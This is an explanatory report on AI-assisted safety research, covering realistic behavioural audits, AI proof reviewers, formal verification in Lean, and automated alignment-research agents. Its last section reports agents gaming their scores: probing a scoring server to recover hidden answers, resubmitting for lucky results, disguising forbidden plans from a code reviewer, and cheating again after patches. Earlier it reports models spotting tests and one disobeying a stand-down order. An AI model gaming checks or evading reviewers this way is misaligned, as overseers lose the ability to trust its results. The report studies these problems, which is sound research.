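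More transcripts help up to a point. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 briefs twice on each target model, producing 362 transcripts per model. If none of them showed bad behaviour, the rule of three for error-free samples would put the rate of bad behaviour below about 0.8%. That limit would apply only to conversations like the ones those briefs produce, and only if the judge missed nothing.

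### When the target notices the test

An audit that finds no bad behaviour is also less informative if the target model behaved well because it recognised the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which certain models said they suspected a test 17% to 21% of the time. The true rate could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic tried to make Petri more realistic by rewriting its briefs and adding a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, the changes cut voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. They also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets missed them, so a model can look better in a more realistic audit because it didn't notice the opportunity.

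Because a model may suspect it is being audited without saying so, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. In audits that tempted a model to cheat on a coding task, the judge picked the audit 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated.

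Real materials don't help much when the situation is implausible. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the audit passed for real almost 0% of the time even with the real materials. Rewriting the brief raised this to 15.0%, and combining the new brief with the real materials raised it to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues found that real chats containing harmful requests looked more like tests to their judge than ordinary coding sessions did, so an audit about serious harm probably can't pass for real 50% of the time when compared with ordinary conversations.

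Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's messages before the target saw it. The auditor revised the message, and the copy chose the most realistic version. This used about as much computing as running the auditor for 235 turns instead of 30, but no extra human time.

| Target | Standard audit passes for real | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
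| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after this, three of the four targets could distinguish the audits from real use at least three quarters of the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do so more than 90% of the time. For coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside the software it would use in practice. With both methods, GPT-5.5's rate on coding audits rose from 0.1% to 9%.

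More realistic audits found different problems. In the standard audits, the auditor often stated a harmful purpose openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The realistic audits hid the harmful part in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often. The number of transcripts that scored high for this kind of compliance rose from 4 to 19, out of nearly 150. A team that ran only the standard audits would have overestimated the model's safety.

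GPT-5.5 changed in the opposite direction. In one brief, it monitored emissions at a power station and could notify the regulator. In the standard audit, it discovered falsified figures and eventually disobeyed an order to stand down by sending another alert. In the realistic version, emissions stayed within the permit and nobody ordered it to stand down. It raised a single alert through the approved channel and left the rest to management. A reader can easily confirm from the first transcript that GPT-5.5 disobeyed the order, but the realistic version doesn't show what it would do if it received such an order in real use.

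An auditor that tries to be believable tends to drift from its brief. The judge's rating of how closely the audits of GPT-5.5 followed their briefs fell from 0.88 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drift was smaller for the other three targets.

Realistic audits also take longer to read. The share that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 18% to 72% with GPT-5.5. If reading times doubled, each real finding in the original 1,000-transcript example would take about 45 minutes instead of 22, still far less than the ten hours it would take without a judge.

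## How reliable are AI reviews of proofs?

AI reviewers find enough real errors in proofs to be worth an author's time, but they pass too many wrong proofs for anyone to rely on their approval alone. A formal proof checker can verify a proof reliably, as long as someone confirms that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

An AI that only suggests possible errors to an author can be useful even if it is wrong quite often, because the author knows the proof and can usually dismiss a mistaken objection in a few minutes. If the AI misses an error, she is no worse off than she would be without it, unless she skips her own check because the AI found nothing.

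An AI that certifies proofs replaces the human check, so nobody looks again when it passes a wrong proof. Other people may then build on a false theorem for months. The AI therefore needs a very low rate of false accepts.

An AI can also translate a proof into a language such as Lean and have the proof checker decide whether it is valid. Lean usually rejects a badly translated step, and the AI can then try again. But if the AI mistranslates the theorem itself, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different statement.

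### Suggesting errors to authors

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) sends authors a list of possible problems before they submit a paper. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tool doesn't simply ask a model to review the whole paper. A single call to the model doesn't have enough room to reason through every proof, and many calls produce too many objections. In the paper's example, each call raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, so a person has to read about 100 issues to find one such error.

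PAT splits the paper into segments by theme and gives the hardest ones more computing time. Separate agents review the segments, each with the full paper for context. Another agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to theorems that don't exist.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, a benchmark of papers with errors that led to a correction or retraction. The 26 papers contained 29 errors in proofs or equations. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a paper on dual Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim that PAT refuted with a counterexample.

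The test included only 29 errors, so PAT's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The corrections were also public, so the model may have seen some in training. Because every paper in the test had a known error, the result doesn't show how often PAT objects to correct proofs. False alarms would also be hard to count in these papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced SPOT, warns that the papers may contain other, unlabelled errors.

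Google has also tried PAT on new papers. In November 2025, it offered the tool to authors submitting to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), and in January 2026 to authors submitting to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions in all, and only the authors saw the reports.

Of the STOC authors who let Google publish their feedback, 97% found the Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) helpful, according to *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025). At ICML, 92.1% of 869 respondents said they would use it again, according to *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues).

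At STOC, 11.6% of respondents said that PAT had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, as did 35.4% of ICML respondents whose papers included theory. One author described a simple bug that had "evaded us for months" and took seven or eight pages of new technical material to fix.

Neither account gives the time authors spent reading the reports. If each respondent spent an hour, that comes to about three hours per serious gap at ICML and nearly nine at STOC. Checking a long proof line by line can take a person days, so even nine hours would be a good use of time.

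False alarms didn't deter the authors. Only 55.8% of respondents at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and PAT sometimes flagged a correct proof as wrong. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say the authors could easily filter out such mistakes because they were experts. A safety researcher who borrows a theorem from an unfamiliar field would find this harder.

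An AI reviewer can also find errors that human reviewers have missed. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes one such error, in a cryptography preprint that claimed an important breakthrough. A Gemini model noticed a subtle mismatch between a definition and its implementation. Independent experts confirmed the error, and the authors revised the preprint.

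### What satisfaction surveys leave out

Authors can report the errors that PAT found, but they don't know about the ones it missed, so an author may be pleased with a clean report even if the main theorem has a gap. The 97% approval at STOC is therefore compatible with almost any rate of missed errors. To measure that rate, experts would have to check a random sample of the papers in which PAT found nothing serious, or plant errors in papers and count how many it finds.

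The surveys may also overstate how satisfied authors were. ICML's survey received 869 responses for the roughly 4,500 papers reviewed there, and authors who got little from the tool may have been less likely to reply.

The two accounts of the ICML survey also differ. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues report that 90.7% of 733 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the retrospective gives 73.3% of 869. The 136 extra respondents can't fully explain the difference, because even if all of them had found the feedback unhelpful, the second figure would have been about 76.5%.

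### How often AI reviewers pass wrong proofs

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 600 AI-written solutions to university textbook problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reviewed each solution eight times against a reference solution. The system accepted a solution only if no review found a substantive error. Mathematicians then judged the same solutions without seeing the AI's verdicts.

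The system erred on 8.7% of the solutions it accepted and 18.1% of those it rejected. The error rate among accepted solutions ranged from 6.8% in mathematical analysis to 11.4% in differential geometry, but with only 100 solutions per subject, the differences could easily be due to chance.

These percentages depend on the share of solutions that were right, which was about half. They imply two error rates that don't depend on that share: the system passed about 7% of the wrong solutions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. If only one solution in ten had been right, a system with the same error rates would have accepted about eight right solutions and six or seven wrong ones out of every 100, so nearly half of the solutions it accepted would have been wrong.

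The number of reviews that found no error is more informative than the verdict alone.

| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Right, according to mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

When only one review objects, the solution is usually correct. A person who checks only these cases reads about 8% of the solutions and recovers about half of the correct ones that the system rejected.

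Whether to trust the accepted solutions without reading them depends on how much time a wrong one would waste. Suppose checking a proof by hand takes four hours and catches every error. Skipping the check saves four hours per accepted proof, but 8.7% of those proofs are wrong, so it saves time overall only if a wrong proof wastes less than about 46 hours. Skipping the check may be fine for a practice problem, but probably not for a lemma that a whole paper depends on.

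Part of the 8.7% may reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. Two mathematicians who judged the same 180 solutions agreed on 89.4% of them. When both rejected a solution, they picked the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time. However, the AI had a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

AI reviewers can do much worse without a reference solution. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

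| Model | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the correct proofs but rejected fewer than 40% of the wrong ones. Kong and colleagues combine these two rates into a "Balanced F1" score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. When the explanations count too, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 65.1. The gap between the last two columns matters to authors because a reviewer that rejects a proof for the wrong reason doesn't help them fix it.

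These proofs were harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues chose ones on which repeated AI reviews had disagreed and removed the obvious cases. Newer models also do better on a different benchmark of competition problems. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that four of them averaged between 81% and 86% accuracy across right and wrong proofs, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring highest.

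Asking several of these models may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another set of 200 proofs, all four mislabelled the same 26. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of the 26 may be errors in the benchmark, though, because its automated labelling sometimes marks sound steps as wrong.

A reviewer can be right in most of its objections and still miss most errors. In Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, and an AI judge checked the 1,395 proofs. The judge raised 29 objections, and two experts upheld 26. In the other three, the judge had faulted a proof for leaving out a case that the standard English edition covers but the proposition doesn't require.

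PAT also scored 26 out of 29 on SPOT, but that was the share of known errors it found, whereas Li and colleagues measured the share of reported errors that were real. They instructed their judge to give borderline proofs the benefit of the doubt, which should make its objections more reliable but cause it to miss more errors. The experts, who were co-authors of the study, read only 18 of the proofs it passed. They found no errors, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%.

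### How errors add up over a long proof

Checking a proof one step at a time gives a reviewer more chances to catch an error, but also more chances to reject a correct proof. If the reviewer wrongly objects to a correct step with probability $a$, and its mistakes are independent, a correct proof with $n$ steps passes with probability

$$(1-a)^n.$$

If an AI reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of correct steps, a correct 60-step proof passes review 94% of the time. At 1%, it passes only 55% of the time. If the proof must pass eight reviews, its chance at the 0.1% rate would fall to 62% if the reviews were independent, but they may not be, because a model often repeats its own mistakes.

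Longer proofs that pass review are also more likely to contain an error. Suppose an AI gets 1% of its steps wrong, and the reviewer misses 5% of the wrong steps but never flags a correct one. About 3% of the 60-step proofs that pass will contain an error. For 300-step proofs, the share rises to about 14%, even though the reviewer checks each step just as well.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a strict version of this method on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them wrong. The agent had to write out each step in more detail and say whether each fact it used came from the proof, from outside literature or from basic logic, and it accepted a proof only if it could justify every step. It rejected all 10 wrong proofs, while an ordinary review of the whole proof caught eight. The two that the ordinary review missed contained false claims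 about unfamiliar mathematics, presented in a convincing format.

The strict method also failed to verify three of the 11 correct proofs. One of them relied on a certain group being "linear", meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Experts in the field would take this for granted, but the agent lacked that background and did not accept the assumption. An author could resolve the objection by adding one sentence, which may even improve the paper. The method caught all 10 wrong proofs, but a method that misses a quarter of wrong proofs would still do so about one time in 18.

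*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checks each module separately. One proof had established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} shows that this doesn't follow, and the method caught the mistake.

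Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on competition problems and on 100 research papers with 109 known errors. For any share of errors found, it raised fewer false alarms than a review of the whole proof. With either kind of review, more runs found more errors but also raised more false alarms. An author might reasonably choose many runs, since she can discard bad objections. But even many runs can't certify a proof, because they could all miss the same error.

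### What a formal proof checker changes

With Lean, people no longer have to read the steps of a proof, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

The invariant subspace problem is a good example. It concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend the lengths and angles of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded operator is a linear map that can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor. For decades, mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space sends some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that the answer is no. The proof constructs an operator $T$ on the Hilbert space $\ell^2$ such that, for every closed subspace $M$,

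$$T(M)\subseteq M \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M=\{0\}\ \text{ or }\ M=\ell^2.$$

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check of the Lean version. The auditors rebuilt it from scratch, ran it through three proof checkers, and confirmed that it has no unproved steps and uses only three standard axioms. The proof depends on 55,855 definitions and theorems, but nobody has to follow all of them to trust the result.

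The auditors also traced every definition in the theorem's statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but not necessarily angles. If the statement had been about Banach spaces, the proof could have passed every mechanical check without settling the problem.

A smaller slip, such as leaving the words "infinite-dimensional" out of the statement, could have made the theorem trivial. A one-dimensional space has no subspaces except zero and itself, so any operator on it would count as a counterexample. Lean would accept a proof that used such an operator, because it would correctly prove the statement as written, even though that was not the intended statement.

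Mistakes of this kind do occur. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture because the version in its source followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis. In a discussion in the Lean community (2026), one user thought that a mostly AI-written statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong, and asked whether any expert had checked it. *OpenFrontiers* used AI agents to write and review Lean statements for its benchmark, so AI also does part of this last check.

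The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean show a bogus proof of the theorem as correct. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running a proof through several independently written checkers, as Go Check Yourself did, makes a bug like this much less likely to go unnoticed.

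Translating a proof into Lean used to be the main obstacle. Barkallah and colleagues say that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert work, even with AI assistance. But Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a complete formal proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely autonomously. The proof has 29,511 theorems and, by Anthropic's count, about 13 million lines of code. Reading that much code would be impractical, but the theorem itself takes only one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2.

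A proof can be correct even if its translation into Lean fails. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had models write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without feedback from Lean. In more than a third of the failed proofs, the first failure looked like a problem with the Lean code, such as applying a rule in the wrong direction. An AI auditor judged 77% to 93% of these steps mathematically sound, depending on the type of failure. Lean's rejection of a first attempt is therefore only weak evidence against the proof, although its acceptance is strong evidence for the formal statement.

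### What has changed since the 700-problem study

The Google DeepMind study of 700 open Erdős problems, described in the second section, shows how badly an AI reviewer can do when most of the answers it checks are wrong. Feng and colleagues found that 137 of the answers that passed the AI's own verifier were fundamentally flawed, and only 6.5% were useful.

The verifier may still have caught most of the wrong answers. If all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, it passed about 22% of the wrong answers. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones so heavily that the ones it passed still made up most of the final list.

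Feng and colleagues saved expert time by checking in two stages. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas quickly cut the list to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined those, so they had to check only about two candidates for each useful answer. The first group may have thrown out some good answers, a risk Feng and colleagues accepted to keep the list manageable.

Lean would have caught the 137 flawed proofs but not the 50 correct answers to misread questions. The website's wording of problem 75 matched its source paper, but Erdős himself had misstated the problem there, and the team found this out only by consulting outside experts. Lean also can't check whether a result is new. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted other experts.

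*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the figure of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, though it is sometimes quoted as one. The 13 include results that were already published, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

AI has become much better at mathematics since that study, which used a model from December 2025. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The results covered three Erdős problems and included a proof that non-sofic groups exist, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists many more problems that papers report as settled with AI, including Erdős's unit-distance problem.

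When a result comes with a Lean proof, people mainly have to check the statement and judge whether the result is new and interesting. But *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* warns against treating its list as a definitive count, and such lists leave out the time people spent on failures. The remaining problems are also harder on average, as the 3% success rate in the second section's Lean-based test suggests.

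### Proofs in alignment theory

There is very little evidence on AI help with proofs in alignment theory. None of the studies above tests such proofs separately. PAT may have reviewed some AI safety papers for ICML, but the published survey results don't distinguish them from the rest. The error rates for textbook exercises and research mathematics are therefore only a rough guide to the error rates for alignment proofs.

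AI reviewers can probably check the algebra in an alignment proof about as well as in any other proof of similar difficulty. Checking whether the theorem captures the intended safety claim is likely to be harder. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that an agent trained in a certain way will never disable its off switch. She writes a formal model of the agent, and an AI proves the theorem in Lean. If none of the actions in her model can affect the switch, the theorem is true of every agent, however it was trained. Lean will accept the proof, and an AI reviewer looking for invalid steps won't find any.

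For the invariant subspace problem, the auditors could compare the Lean statement with a definition that mathematicians had agreed on for decades. Alignment researchers often have no agreed definition of the property they care about, such as honesty or willingness to accept correction. Lean can save a researcher days of checking steps, but she or another expert still has to judge whether the formal version captures that property and whether its assumptions hold for real systems.

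## What happens when AI runs the whole experiment?

AI agents can now run some safety experiments from start to finish and get better results than people did on the same problem. This has worked when success is measured by a number that people have made hard to cheat. On open-ended questions, agents have done the engineering well but shown poor judgement, and experts have rejected the papers the agents wrote.

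### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues published their study of automated alignment researchers, introduced in the first section, in April 2026. They wanted to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student had to learn from those labels to judge better than its teacher.

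The score was the performance gap recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 65% using only the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could write code, train models and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could reuse one another's code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best score was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

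Two people working eight-hour days for a week would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its next study, so the agents got a much better result for about the same money. But the agents worked about seven times as many hours, and they could invent methods, while the two researchers had only tuned existing ones.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, trained the student on only half the examples. It favoured examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, and it measured similarity by the student's internal activity. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", though they found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive.

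People still helped guide the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

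### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs instead.

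Some agents trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Others used the scoring server to work out the hidden answers. An agent would change its prediction for one test example, resubmit, and see whether the score rose. If there are $N$ test examples and $G$ is the gap in accuracy between the teacher and the ideal student, correcting one prediction raises the score by

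$$\frac{1}{N\,G}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a gap of 20 percentage points, that is 0.005, small but easy to see. The agents used this trick on the five examples they were least sure about.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but when Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents budgeted their submissions carefully and kept cheating.

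Even without deliberate cheating, an agent that submits hundreds of times to the same test tends to keep methods that happen to suit that test. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. Harder questions of the same kind don't always expose this problem, because they may contain the same exploitable patterns. In maths and coding, methods that relied on these patterns also did well on the harder test questions. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

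They did this with two of the best methods from the chat task. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects the labels accordingly. It had scored 0.78, according to the technical report, though the shorter account calls it the agents' most effective method. In the production trial it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's own preferences were too weak on the production data to correct many labels, and Wen and colleagues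 suspect that they didn't extract those preferences well. This single trial is therefore weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a follow-up study that blocked many of these tricks. The paper first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

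The agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten such failures in open models with two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, choose a method and describe it in a short paper. Another AI checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

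For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another, the ordinary average is about 33%, but the geometric mean is only 8%. A method scores zero overall if there is a single benchmark it fails to improve. This makes it much harder to get a good score by exploiting a quirk of one benchmark.

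The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models behaved better than the originals in nearly all the audits with Petri, the tool described in the fifth section.

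For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each method. Chen and colleagues then implemented these methods and scored them in the same way. The agents beat the best human method on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. If all five agents ran for the full 6.4 hours, beating the best human method cost about $128 plus the cost of the graphics processors, while a single human method could cost up to $1,200.

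The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw a result, while the agents could try an idea, see its score and revise it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed a check on the model's general abilities. A researcher with a second attempt might have fixed that. On the other four failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to outscore the best human idea.

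The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the best would appear about eight points better than it was. This luck can't explain the improvements on benchmarks the agents never saw, but it does exaggerate their lead over people.

The human and AI ideas were sometimes similar. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. The AI version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everything the user said. The agents' main advantage may have been the number of ideas they could test, rather than the quality of each idea.

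Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the researchers' proposals and 30 that didn't, and the two groups reached similar scores. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This seems to conflict with the April study, where separate starting points helped a lot. The reason may be that the August agents' initial literature survey had already given them enough directions to choose from.

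### What a high score can hide

A model can score better on safety tests just by becoming less capable. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But their check was not very sensitive, because it rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and a score near 75%, each interval extends about six percentage points either way, so a model could lose almost 12 points and still pass.

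Chen and colleagues estimate that the check would miss drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, and some of the real losses were close to that. Instruction-following got worse with all ten winning methods, and fell by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. A larger test would have shown how much of this was noise, and would have taken computing time but very little human time.

Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten kinds of failure at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another method scored more than twice as high, at 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The same problem accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

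Skye and Eam (2026) found a similar problem in a much smaller experiment, described in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma 4 model that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. On questions that the agent had not practised on, harmful answers fell from 470 of 663 judgements to one. But refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348, or about 7%. This exceeded the limit of five percentage points, which the winning version had met on the practice questions.

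Scores may also keep rising during the search after the models stop getting safer. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different places in the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The difference between the last two is well within the noise, so the later gains in the search may not have made the model any safer. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output, the winner was only 0.4 points better than the middle method. The audit covered a small sample of methods and only two of the ten failures.

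Deliberate cheating was less of a problem than in April. After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and a second pass confirmed the suspicious cases. Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and eight disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some did more than one of these). None of the 39 won, and only one reached the top three for its failure.

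The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor detected. The figure is also low partly because the agents had fewer chances to cheat. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they couldn't work out the test answers one at a time. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score could tamper with the scoring itself.

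### Training a stronger model

The April study took a method that worked on small models and tried it on a production model. In August, Chen and colleagues had an agent search for a solution directly on a production model. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To keep the experiment cheap, the researchers let Sonnet create training data but not change the training method.

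In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Published training methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands of examples or more for this stage.

This is much stronger evidence than the April trial that automated research can improve a production model. However, the 65% comes from the same kind of Petri audit on which Sonnet was optimising its score, so the figure is again the best of many attempts on a familiar test. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

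### Where the human time went

People in these studies spent little time proposing methods and much more deciding how to judge them. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses. They checked that the official answers were correct, that the benchmark added something other benchmarks didn't, and that bad responses showed the failure being tested. A false answer doesn't show deception, for example, if the model misread the question.

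If reading each item takes two minutes, checking one benchmark takes 100 minutes. Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to work on and one held-out benchmark, which makes 40 to 60 in all. Checking them at that rate would take 67 to 100 hours, or less than four minutes for each of the 1,601 methods, plus the time spent on benchmarks that turned out to be unsuitable. In the second section's terms, people did most of the checking once, as setup, instead of repeating it for every output.

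Even if all 25 sampled answers are correct, as many as 11% of the benchmark's answers could still be wrong. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise, but a consistent flaw is more dangerous. For instance, if a benchmark counts every refusal as safe, a search through 150 methods will probably find one that exploits this flaw.

Held-out tests protect against this, but they need careful design. Chen and colleagues wanted each one to test the same underlying failure in an unfamiliar setting. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection placed the hidden instructions in the output of the model's tools. The team stored the held-out data under a separate user account so that the agents couldn't read it.

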